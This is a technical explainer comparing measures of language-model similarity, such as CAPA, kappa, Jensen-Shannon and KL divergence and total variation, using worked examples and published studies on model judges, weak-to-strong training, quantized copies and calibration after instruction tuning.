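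On 18 benchmarks, the correlations with the original similarities were mostly between 0.95 and 0.99. The lowest was a rank correlation of 0.925, for JS divergence on a set of yes-or-no questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues conclude that the most likely tokens determine the result and that the many unlikely ones hardly matter.

This comparison was between questions within one model, so the result may not fully apply to comparisons between models. Two unrelated questions usually have different likely answers, so the likely tokens account for most of the divergence. Two capable models answering the same question often agree on the likely answer, so more of the difference is in the tail, where KL and JS divergence differ most. A high correlation also shows only that the measures order pairs similarly, not that a threshold for one can be used for another.

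### Why accurate models have low divergence

Two accurate models have a low divergence even if they are unrelated, because both favour the correct options. With top-1 answers, the unrelated models from earlier that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions agree on 81.3% of them, so their mean JS divergence is 0.187. For two equally unrelated models that are each 50% accurate, it is 0.667.

Flat distributions also reduce divergences. In *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026) found small JS distances between DNA models that gave every token roughly the same probability.

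Goel and colleagues call adjusting JS divergence for accuracy an open problem. They mention one possible solution, which is to treat 1 − JS as agreement and use it in the same formula as CAPA. Chance agreement would again be calculated from two reference models, one for each real model. On every question, a reference model gives the correct option the average probability that its real model gives to correct options. They decided against this approach because the result would be hard to interpret.

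A more basic problem is that the formula is undefined when the two models have the same mean correct probability. In the two-question example, both means are 0.55, so both reference models give (0.55, 0.45), with the correct option first. The JS divergence between them is zero, which makes chance agreement 1 and the denominator zero. If model 2 gave (0.58, 0.42) on question 2 instead of (0.6, 0.4), its mean would be 0.56, and the adjusted value would be finite but absurd, at about −600.

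CAPA can use these reference models because the average of a product of two unrelated quantities is the product of their averages, so replacing each model's varying probabilities with their mean doesn't change the expected match rate. The same replacement would change the expected JS divergence, because unrelated models differ in which questions their probabilities go up and down on, and averaging removes that variation.

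### A permutation baseline

A usable baseline must keep the variation and remove only the link between the models' answers to the same question. One way to do this is to compare model 1's distribution on each question with model 2's distributions on all the questions. The following calculation illustrates the idea and is not an established measure.

First put the correct option in first place. Model 1's distributions are then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), and model 2's are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). The JS divergences for all four pairings are:

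| | Model 2, question 1 | Model 2, question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, question 1 | 0.047 | 0.214 |
| Model 1, question 2 | 0.191 | 0.035 |

The average of the four is the expected divergence, 0.122. The observed divergence is the average for pairings on the same question, 0.041. The adjusted value is

1 − observed / expected = 1 − 0.041/0.122 = 0.66

A value of 1 means the distributions are identical on every question, and 0 means they are no closer on the same question than on different ones. Half of the pairings in this example are on the same question, which lowers the expected divergence. Leaving them out would raise the result to 0.80, but would make almost no difference on a test with hundreds of questions.

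With more than two options, the order of the wrong ones is arbitrary, so the expected divergence should be an average over all their orders. The two unrelated pairs described earlier, with accuracies of 90% and 50%, then both score 0.

The same procedure works for other measures of disagreement:

| Measure of disagreement | Observed | Expected | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws differ, 1 − Σ p1·p2 | 0.390 | 0.495 | 0.21 |
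| Total variation, 1 − Σ min(p1, p2) | 0.200 | 0.350 | 0.43 |
| JS distance | 0.201 | 0.326 | 0.38 |
| JS divergence | 0.041 | 0.122 | 0.66 |

The top row shows CAPA, and the row for total variation shows fuzzy kappa with the correct option listed first. Taking the square root of the JS divergence lowers the result from 0.66 to 0.38, although it doesn't change which of two distributions is closer to a third. An adjusted value is therefore meaningful only when compared with others from the same measure.

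The permutation baseline adjusts for accuracy but not for shared difficulty, which raises the adjusted value more than it raises CAPA. The two models from earlier that know the same easy half of a test and guess on the rest have identical answer distributions on every question, so their observed divergence is 0 and their adjusted value is 1, compared with a CAPA of 0.33.

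## What studies found with different measures

The measures can differ widely on constructed examples, but CAPA and the measures that use only top-1 answers have usually supported the same conclusions on real models. Divergences have given different results from these measures in studies that compared models of very different ability and in studies that compared a model with compressed copies of itself.

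### Judges and the models they mark

Goel and colleagues tested whether model judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. From MMLU-Pro, a test of hard problems in 14 subjects, they used the 8,707 questions that make sense without the answer options. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to compute the CAPA between each model and each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key, and a model's judge score was the share marked right.

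The correlation between judge score and CAPA averaged 0.84 across the nine judges. Part of this correlation comes from accuracy, because better models deserve higher scores and also tend to be more similar to capable judges. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of each quantity that accuracy predicts and correlate the remainders. These ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B. The estimates are imprecise because most are based on only 38 models. The 95% confidence interval for Llama 3.3 70B, for example, runs from 0.03 to 0.60.

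The conclusion doesn't seem to depend on using probabilities. In an appendix, Goel and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.90 with CAPA, which uses probabilities, and 0.85 with error consistency, which doesn't. The main text gives 0.84 for CAPA, and they don't explain this difference, which is larger than the gap between the two measures.

A higher correlation with judge scores doesn't show that CAPA measures similarity better. A plain count of matching answers might correlate even more strongly, because both the count and judge scores rise with accuracy. Comparing partial correlations would be fairer, but Goel and colleagues report them only for CAPA.

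The control for accuracy has a weakness whichever measure is used, because it relies on multiple-choice accuracy while the judges marked free-text answers. When five judges with access to the correct answers marked the free-text responses, most models did 5 to 10% worse than on multiple choice, but the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did unusually well. Five of the nine judges belong to those two families. Some of the apparent favouritism towards similar models may therefore be credit for free-text answers that were better than multiple-choice accuracy suggested. This could apply to the paper's opening example, in which Qwen2.5 72B gave Qwen2.5 7B a score of 71% and Llama 3.1 70B a score of 67%, although their multiple-choice accuracies were 41% and 51%. Repeating the partial correlations with free-text accuracy would test this.

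Even with a perfect control, the experiment would show only a correlation. Goel and colleagues note that proving a causal effect would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

Goel and colleagues next studied weak-to-strong training, in which a larger student model is trained on labels produced by a smaller supervisor model. The student can become more accurate than its supervisor, and the researchers suspected that it gains more when the two models have learned different things.

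One study paired four supervisor models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three student models of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks with two possible answers. Each supervisor first learned the task from correct labels, then labelled new examples for the student. The students started at an average accuracy of 75.1% and gained 7.4 percentage points from training.

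The correlation between the student's gain and the pair's CAPA before training was −0.85, so students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. It fell to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. Squared, these correlations mean that CAPA accounts for 72% of the variation in gains without the control and 12% of the remaining variation with it. One reason for the drop may be that a student close to guessing has a CAPA near zero with any supervisor and also has the most room to improve.

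All three measures showed the same trend. CAPA had the strongest correlation with the gains, but Goel and colleagues say that using probabilities added little beyond error consistency, which is the same as discrete CAPA on these two-option tasks. One minus the Jensen-Shannon measure gave a noisier plot and a weaker correlation.

The agreement between measures is less impressive than it sounds, because similarity varied mostly between tasks and little between pairs of models on the same task. Almost any reasonable measure would detect differences that large. For the same reason, the 180 training runs amount to fewer than 180 independent observations, and may be closer to 15.

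The choice of supervisors also matters. Goel and colleagues dropped three other weak models because training on their labels made some students worse. These supervisors were less accurate than their students. Low similarity can mean that a supervisor has knowledge the student lacks or just that it makes more mistakes, and a developer can't tell which from a measure of agreement alone.

A comparison that uses no similarity measure gives better evidence that students learn something new from their supervisors. Goel and colleagues trained another copy of each student on correct labels, to show what the student could do with its own knowledge. On questions that this copy got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time when the supervisor was right, but only about 12% of the time when the supervisor was also wrong. Random variation between training runs would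 produce roughly that 12%.

### Similarity and capability

In the result that drew the most attention, Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They took published answers from 130 models, divided the models into five bands by accuracy, and averaged each model's CAPA with models in the same band from other developers. The rise appeared in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro.

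CAPA values can still be small. In a separate comparison of base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from different developers, CAPA ranged from 0.01 to 0.04. Among the instruction-tuned versions of those models, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

Discrete CAPA and error consistency also rose with accuracy, so the trend does not depend on the probabilities. Kim and colleagues found a similar trend with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Their results were similar when they counted all matching answers, or only those on questions that at least one model got wrong.

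These results are not equally informative. The count of all matching answers would rise with accuracy even among unrelated models. CAPA and error consistency adjust for accuracy, but not for some questions being easier or harder for all models. The 130 models include some as small as Pythia 160M, and two models that guess at random have an expected value of zero on both measures, so both measures will rise if stronger models learn to answer the same easy questions.

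The measure used by Kim and colleagues avoids this problem because it leaves out correct answers. It gives the clearest evidence that stronger models choose the same wrong options more often. The cause is still uncertain. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong options are closer to the truth, and more accurate models may choose these more often. Two capable models that each eliminate the absurd options will choose the same wrong option more often than two weak ones, even if neither influenced the other.

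The newest of the 130 models date from 2024, so the evidence doesn't show whether the trend continues in the much more capable models released since. All of the evidence also comes from multiple-choice tests, while people mostly use these models to write free text.

### Why Jensen-Shannon divergence stayed flat

JS divergence showed no clear trend with capability and varied widely between models, although Goel and colleagues say in their main text that alternative measures gave consistent trends.

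JS divergence has no adjustment for accuracy, so it makes accurate models look more alike than they are. That alone should make the apparent similarity rise faster, but the line is flat, so something else must have pushed the divergence up.

The most likely explanation is sharpness. Weak models often spread their probability over many options, so their distributions are close together even when their top-1 answers differ. Stronger models tend to be more confident, so each disagreement between them produces a large divergence. The two effects can cancel, as in this constructed example with four-option questions, where every model gives its top-1 answer the probability in the second row and divides the rest equally among the other options.

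| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 40% | 80% |
| Probability on the top-1 answer | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Questions with different top-1 answers | 72% | 20% |
| Mean JS divergence | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.50 |
| Discrete CAPA | 0 | 0.42 |
| CAPA | 0 | 0.19 |

The two weaker models are unrelated. The two stronger models are both right on 72% of questions and choose the same wrong option on another 8%. Their top-1 answers differ far less often than the weaker pair's, but each difference adds 0.62 to the total divergence, compared with 0.18 for the weaker pair. The mean divergences of the two pairs are therefore almost equal, although the stronger pair is more similar on every other measure.

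Rochkoulets and colleagues studied DNA models whose flat distributions made them seem to agree with one another as well as text models do. When they kept only the most likely tokens in each distribution, the distances between DNA models grew, while those between text models barely changed.

The same check on the 130 models would show whether flat distributions among the weakest ones hide a trend. The permutation baseline from the previous section would also help, because it compares the observed divergence with the divergence expected from equally sharp distributions. Until someone runs these checks, the flat line is weak evidence against the trend.

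### One model in several languages

Mishra and colleagues used CAPA to test whether eight Gemma and Qwen models gave the same answers in 20 languages. The questions came from GlobalMMLU, a translated test of general knowledge. Larger and more accurate models were more consistent across languages, and consistency was higher in science and mathematics than in the humanities. A model was generally more similar to itself across languages than to other models in the same language.

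Mishra and colleagues report that all their results hold with other measures. They discuss Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi and RankC, which compares how two models rank the options. RankC is a weighted average of the overlap between the models' top choices, their top two, and so on, with the most weight on the top choice. In the earlier three-option example, where the models share a top-1 answer but have different second choices, the overlaps are 1, 0.5 and 1, and RankC is 0.88. Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi are both 1 because they use only the top-1 answers, while CAPA is −0.13.

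Measures that differ this much on an example can still support the same conclusion on real data, but their agreement strengthens some conclusions more than others. Cohen's kappa is a useful check on the result that models are most similar to themselves across languages because, unlike CAPA, it subtracts the agreement that comes from a model preferring the same option positions in every language.

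Kappa is less useful for checking the trend with accuracy, because it doesn't adjust for accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The same problem affects the finding that different models agree more in languages with more Wikipedia articles. The correlation was 0.92, but models are usually also more accurate in those languages. CAPA adjusts for accuracy, but it too will be near zero in any language where the models are mostly guessing.

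### Compressed copies of a model

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing its weights with fewer bits. Developers usually check a compressed copy by measuring its accuracy, but accuracy stays the same if the copy loses some correct answers and gains as many others. A changed answer is often called a flip. *Accuracy Is Not All You Need*, a 2024 paper by Dutta and colleagues, proposed reporting flips and KL divergence alongside accuracy.

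Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested five models on four benchmarks, each at full precision and five levels of compression. When they compressed Teuken 7B to 4 bits, its accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, fell only from 68.9% to 68.7%. But 4.84% of its answers switched between right and wrong, and the total variation from the original model was 0.56.

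Total variation is so much larger than the flip rate because Qamar and colleagues calculated it over every token that could follow the prompt, not just the two answers. If the original model would begin its reply with "The" and the compressed copy with "A", total variation rises even if both prefer the same answer. Qamar and colleagues prove that grouping tokens into answers can lower total variation and JS divergence but never raise them. The 0.56 therefore reflects a large change in what the model would write next, not a change in 56% of its answers.

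The divergences were still useful for choosing between compression methods. They generally rose as compression became stronger, while accuracy sometimes went up and sometimes down. They also tended to be lower for a 4-bit format that keeps sensitive parts of the model at higher precision than for one that treats all parts alike and uses a similar amount of memory.

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, report that Vicuna 7B had an accuracy of 0.52 on Winogrande, a test with two options per question, both before and after compression to 6 bits. But the two versions were both right on only 29.4% of questions, and kappa was 0.106, close to what two unrelated models would give.

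Compression may not be the main cause. On ARC, a science test, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.741 without compression, 0.628 at 8 bits and 0.620 in one of the 4-bit formats. Vicuna's score on the same test rose from 0.594 to 0.699 at 8 bits. A large change at the mildest compression, followed by almost none, suggests that the researchers ran the original models under different conditions from the compressed ones. Vicuna's accuracy on Winogrande was also barely above chance, so small changes could easily have altered its answers.

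Flip rates also need care because researchers define them differently. Rababah and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and its 6-bit copy were both right on 68.2% of ARC questions, and called the remaining 31.8% the flip rate. The original scored 80.8% and the copy 71.0%, so only the original was right on 12.6% of questions and only the copy on 2.8%. Answers therefore changed between right and wrong on 15.4% of questions. The other 16.4% counted as flips were questions both versions got wrong.

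### Which divergence predicts changed answers

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of probability-based and top-1 measures. Felicio compared 19 models with 802 copies altered by compression or random noise, giving each copy the same text as its original. At every position, Felicio recorded the divergence between the copy's and the original's next-token distributions and whether the most likely token had changed.

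Total variation was close to the flip rate, the share of positions where the token changed. The median ratio of flip rate to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. Among copies of one model tested on one set of texts, the flip rate was roughly proportional to the square root of KL divergence. KL divergence was harder to convert into a flip rate because the conversion factor varied fourfold between models and sets of texts.

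The number of flips, where the most likely token changes, grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence. This is because a small change in the logits moves the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to the change, while KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Halving the change roughly halves the number of flips but cuts KL divergence to a quarter.

The conversion factor varies because researchers usually average KL divergence over all tokens before anyone takes the square root. Suppose two passages of 25 tokens each have an average KL divergence of 0.01. In one, every token has a divergence of 0.01, and the square roots add up to 2.5 (25 × 0.1). In the other, a single token has a divergence of 0.25 and the rest have none, so the total is 0.5. The first passage would have about five times as many flips. Solutions to mathematics problems resemble the second passage,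 because most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence.

This matters when a developer compares figures from different reports. For pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, Felicio counted how often each divergence was lower for the copy with more flips.

| Pairs of copies | KL divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same texts | 0.2% | 0.0% |
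| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

Either measure is good enough to rank copies within one report, but total variation is safer across reports.

The close match between total variation and flips was observed across many small changes, but it is not a mathematical rule. In the two-question example, total variation is 0.20 on both questions, yet the models' top-1 answers never differ. Felicio found that the ratio could also fall below 1, with a median of 0.91 for Mistral Nemo on computer code. The match does extend beyond compressed copies. For 20 pairs of a large model and a smaller one from the same family, total variation predicted the flip rate with an average error of 3.6%.

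The answers that change tend to be ones the model was already unsure about. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reports that Proskurina and colleagues had earlier found that 4-bit compression lowers the probability of the correct answer most where the original model had little confidence. Flips between two nearly equal options can therefore make a slightly altered copy look less faithful than it is.

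### Changed answers and accuracy

Neither flips nor divergences show whether a copy has become better or worse. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) separates the two questions with a simple identity:

change in score = share of questions that flip × (2f − 1)

Here f is the share of flips that go from wrong to right. If f is one half, accuracy stays the same however many answers flip. For Teuken 7B on PIQA, a flip rate of 4.84% and a 0.2-point drop in accuracy imply that f is about 0.48, so almost as many answers became right as became wrong.

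Felicio gives an extreme example from Gemma 3 4B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Two methods of removing weights produced the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on six models, accuracy held steady while KL divergence was below 0.01 and then fell roughly linearly as divergence increased. This seems to conflict with Felicio's example, but the tests added increasing amounts of noise to each model, whereas Felicio's example compares two different methods at the same divergence. KL divergence can therefore show how much of one kind of damage a model tolerates, but a threshold set with one method may not hold for another.

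## How overconfidence and miscalibration distort the measures

When researchers compare a compressed model with its original, a divergence of zero means that the two models' output probabilities are the same. By contrast, the value of CAPA for two identical models depends on how confident they are. Post-training, the tuning that turns a base model into a chat assistant, tends to make models overconfident, so it can change CAPA even when every answer stays the same.

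### Self-agreement

Self-agreement is the value a measure gives for a model paired with itself. In the two-question example, two independent draws from model 1 match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 on question 1 and 0.68 on question 2. Observed agreement is the average of these, 0.75. Chance agreement is still 0.505, so model 1 scores 0.49 with itself. Two draws from model 2 match only 55% of the time, so model 2 scores 0.09 with itself. Its score with model 1 is 0.21, so by this measure it is more similar to model 1 than to an exact copy of itself.

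Good calibration doesn't remove the problem. Take all the two-option questions on which a calibrated model gives one option probability q and the other 1 − q. The first option is correct on a share q of them, so the model's mean correct probability on these questions is q·q + (1 − q)(1 − q). That is also the probability that two draws from the model match. Over the whole test, a calibrated model's observed agreement with itself therefore equals its mean correct probability, p̄, and CAPA becomes

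self-agreement = (p̄ − p̄² − (1 − p̄)²) / (1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)²) = (2p̄ − 1) / (2p̄)

This is 0.167 at p̄ = 0.6, 0.375 at 0.8 and 0.444 at 0.9. It approaches 0.5 as p̄ approaches 1, but never reaches it. If every question has n options and the model is calibrated on all of them, the same steps give (np̄ − 1) / (np̄ + n − 2), which has the same limit.

The limit also applies to two different calibrated models with the same mean correct probability, because their draws can't match more often than p̄. If two models share a mean correct probability, a CAPA above 0.5 is a sign that at least one is overconfident. Discrete CAPA avoids the limit only because it treats every model as certain of every answer.

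CAPA stays below 1 for identical models, but Goel and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw. They note that it approaches 1 as both models become certain of the correct options. They also argue that two models that both assign probabilities of (0.999, 0.001) should count as agreeing more than two that both assign (0.8, 0.2), a difference that error consistency doesn't capture.

That is a good reason to use CAPA to predict how often separately sampled models will give the same answer, but a poor reason to use it to find out whether two models have learned the same things. Models P and Q from the first section choose the same answers and are right 60% of the time, but P always gives its choice a probability of 0.9 and Q always gives it 0.6. Two copies of P have a CAPA score of 0.63, two copies of Q score 0.04, and P scores 0.15 with Q. P's self-agreement is higher because of confidence that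 its accuracy doesn't support. Anyone using CAPA to find the model most similar to Q would pick P over a second copy of Q.

Soft Cohen's kappa and soft Scott's pi share this weakness, but divergences and fuzzy kappa don't.

### Sharpening without changing any answer

With two options, the effect of sharpness is easy to isolate. Let s1 and s2 be the two models' sharpness on a question, the larger probability minus the smaller. The sum of products is then

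½(1 + s1·s2) if the top-1 answers match, and ½(1 − s1·s2) if they differ

On question 1 of the example, sharpness is 0.8 for model 1 and 0.4 for model 2, so observed agreement is ½(1 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.66, as before. Making either model sharper raises observed agreement on questions where the top-1 answers match and lowers it where they differ.

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Model 1's distributions become (0.99, 0.01) and (0.94, 0.06), and model 2's become (0.84, 0.16) and (0.69, 0.31). Both models still choose the first option on each question.

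| Sharpened at temperature 0.5 | CAPA | Mean total variation | Mean JS divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Model 2 only | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Model 1 only | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Both models | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Sharpening model 2 alone moves it closer to model 1, and sharpening model 1 alone moves the two further apart, but CAPA rises in both cases. Sharpening both more than doubles CAPA, while total variation hardly changes and JS divergence rises, so a researcher could report that the models had become more alike or less alike depending on the measure. Flattening both with a temperature of 2 lowers CAPA to 0.06.

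As the temperature approaches zero, each distribution concentrates on its top answer and CAPA approaches discrete CAPA, which is 1 here. If discrete CAPA is low, sharpening lowers CAPA instead. Suppose model 2 gave the correct option a probability of 0.4 on question 1 and 0.7 on question 2, so that its top answers differed from model 1's on both. CAPA would be −0.21 before sharpening, −0.50 with both models at a temperature of 0.5, and would approach −1 as the temperature approached zero.

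On three two-option questions, one model might give the correct option probabilities of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.45, while another gives it 0.95, 0.45 and 0.55. Both models strongly favor the correct option on the first question. They are nearly undecided on the other two, where their top-1 answers differ.

| Temperature of both models | CAPA |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | −0.19 |
| Approaching 0 | −0.50 |

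Mild sharpening mostly strengthens the agreement on the first question. Stronger sharpening turns two near-ties into flat contradictions.

### Confident disagreements

Overconfidence also distorts divergences when models disagree. Suppose two models prefer opposite options of a two-option question with equal confidence. The divergences below are in nats, so the maximum JS divergence is 0.69 (1 bit).

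| Each model's probability for its own choice | KL divergence | JS divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.69 | 0.998 |

When two models are confident in different tokens, each further nine in their confidence, such as going from 0.99 to 0.999, adds about 2.3 nats to the KL divergence, without limit. JS divergence and total variation level off, because at 0.99 the distributions already have almost no overlap.

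An average KL divergence can therefore depend on a handful of questions. If two models give identical probabilities on 99 questions and each put 0.999 on a different answer to the hundredth, their mean KL divergence is 0.069 nats. If one model gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.8, 0.2) on all 100 questions, the mean is 0.037 nats. Mean total variation ranks the two cases in the opposite order, at 0.01 and 0.10. A disagreement where both models are 0.99 confident contributes 4.5 nats to the sum, and one at 0.999 contributes 6.9, but for an overconfident model that extra confidence is poor evidence of knowledge.

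### Mean correct probability and accuracy

Miscalibration also affects CAPA's baseline, which depends on each model's mean correct probability. This can differ from accuracy even when a model is calibrated, as it did for model Q. The two are always equal if a model puts all its probability on one answer each time, even if it is miscalibrated. For example, a model that always gives (0.7, 0.3) and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its mean correct probability is 0.58. If it gave (1, 0) instead and was right equally often, it would be badly overconfident, but its mean correct probability would be 0.70.

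Accuracy is an upper bound on mean correct probability for calibrated models, but not in general. Goel and colleagues describe it as an upper bound, yet in their own two-question example, both models have an accuracy of 0.50 and a mean correct probability of 0.55. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) gives another example, in which class A is correct 70% of the time and class B 30%, but a model assigns probability 0.2 to A and 0.8 to B. Its top-1 answer is right 30% of the time, while answers drawn from its distribution are right 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of the time.

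Mean correct probability is the accuracy of sampled answers, whereas accuracy usually refers to top-1 answers. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between whether one response is correct and how often a model would answer the question correctly over many samples. They tested how well each predicts the chance that at least one of k samples solves a mathematics problem. For Qwen3 8B, predictions from the correctness of a single response had a mean squared error of 0.05 for one sample and 0.15 for 64. Predictions from the model's expected accuracy had almost no error at either size. Recording only whether each answer was right loses this information about expected accuracy, which mean correct probability keeps, at least as an average.

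The distinction does not distort CAPA as long as observed and chance agreement are both based on sampled answers. Suppose two unrelated models always give (0.7, 0.3) and are right 70% of the time. Their observed agreement averages 0.513, which equals the chance agreement calculated from their mean correct probabilities, so CAPA is 0. If chance agreement were calculated from their accuracies instead, it would be 0.58, and the same pair would score −0.16. CAPA therefore adjusts for the accuracy of sampled answers, and a change in confidence alone will shift that adjustment.

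### Disagreement as an estimate of error

For a calibrated model, the probability that two draws match equals the probability that one draw is correct. This is a special case of a result in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021). They trained pairs of image classifiers by the same recipe and measured how often the two gave different labels to new images. This disagreement rate can be measured without the correct labels, and it came close to the classifiers' error rate. For classifiers trained on separate data with separate starting weights, the average error was 33.6% and the average disagreement was 34.8%. For classifiers that differed only in their starting weights, the figures were 33.7% and 30.7%.

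The disagreement rate between two trained networks provably equals the error rate, on average, if the whole collection of trained networks is calibrated, meaning that when a share q of the networks chooses a label, that label is correct a share q of the time. With two classes, a pair of networks disagrees with probability 2q(1 − q), which is also the error rate. The same result holds for two draws from one calibrated model.

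These figures give a rough idea of how high CAPA is likely to go. With ten classes, an error of 33.6% and a disagreement of 34.8% correspond to a discrete CAPA of about 0.36. For networks trained on the same pictures by the same method, differing only in their starting weights, discrete CAPA is about 0.44, so even near-duplicates can fall well short of 1.

Kirsch and Gal accept the mathematics but doubt its usefulness. They show that the expected disagreement rate is the error that the averaged model predicts for itself, so the theorem restates what calibration means. They also object that the method is circular. It can estimate error without labels only if the model is calibrated on the new data, and checking that requires labels. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this. In tests with 25 networks, Kirsch and Gal found that calibration got worse as disagreement grew, so the guarantee is weakest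 on the inputs where an error estimate would be most useful.

With more than two options, a good score on the usual test of top-1 confidence doesn't guarantee that the formula for self-agreement applies, because the formula requires the stronger kind of calibration. Suppose a model always assigns three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, its first choice is right 60% of the time, and the third option is correct the rest of the time. Its top-1 confidence is perfectly calibrated, but two draws from its distribution match 52% of the time, while a single draw is correct only 36% of the time.

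Overconfidence makes disagreement between a model's draws an unreliable guide to its error rate. Two draws from model P, which is overconfident, differ 18% of the time, but a single draw is wrong 42% of the time. For model Q, both figures are 48%.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Recent measurements suggest that most chat models are closer to P than to Q. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge. The paper measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by the probability the model gave them and averages the gap between that probability and the share that were correct. It tested the tuned versions with the base model's plain prompt and with the chat template, the formatting that marks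 who is speaking.

| Expected calibration error | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Tuning made every model more accurate and less well calibrated. The loss of calibration ranged from 0.05 for the larger Llama to 0.36 for the smaller Gemma, and it was smaller for the larger model in each family. Two tuned models can therefore differ in sharpness as much as a base model differs from a tuned one.

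Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found the same pattern in written answers to 22,267 factual questions. They measured a model's confidence as the geometric mean of its answer's token probabilities. In each of five pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. For Qwen3 8B, the number rose from 50 to 1,768. The expected calibration error of Mistral Nemo 12B rose from 0.017 to 0.264.

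Huang and colleagues attribute most of this to changes in the models' weights and not to the chat template, but their counts suggest that the template contributed more in two of the three models they checked. Llama 3 8B made 18 such errors as a base model, 637 after tuning with the template, and 108 after tuning without it. Removing the template eliminated about 85% of the increase for Llama 3 8B, about two thirds for Qwen3 8B, and about half for Mistral 7B. In the multiple-choice results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, by contrast, most of the damage remained with the plain prompt. Because the format can matter, a comparison between base and tuned models should state which format each model received.

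Tuned models also tend to repeat their confident errors. Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question that a tuned model had confidently got wrong, and in 68.4% of these cases the model repeatedly gave the same false answer. In a calibrated model, the variation in meaning among sampled answers tracks error. This measure separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well for base models, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, but it scored only 0.51 for tuned models.

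It is less clear why post-training does this. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), part of the reason is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, just like a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing. Miscalibrated models can also be underconfident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models were well calibrated even at a billion parameters or fewer, but became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. Underconfidence flattens the distribution over final answers, which lowers CAPA where models mostly agree.

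### Base and instruction-tuned models

Goel and colleagues found that the option probabilities they used were calibrated for their base models and overconfident for their instruction-tuned models. They also found higher CAPA between tuned models. The table shows all five pairings from their comparison of architectures, which included Falcon3 Mamba, a model that doesn't use the standard transformer design.

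| Pair | Base versions | Instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 7B and Mistral 7B | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral 7B | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 7B | 0.062 | 0.111 |

They suggest that developers tune their models on similar instruction data. That may well be true, but sharper probabilities alone could produce increases of this size. Suppose two models answer four-option questions, are each right half the time, and choose the same answer half the time. Each model assigns its chosen answer a probability of 0.55 before tuning and 0.85 afterwards, and divides the rest equally among the other three options. Tuning doesn't change which answers the models choose.

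| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on the top-1 answer | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| CAPA | 0.036 | 0.153 |
| Discrete CAPA | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Self-agreement of each model | 0.14 | 0.61 |

CAPA quadruples, about the same increase as for Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, although the models share no more knowledge or mistakes than before.

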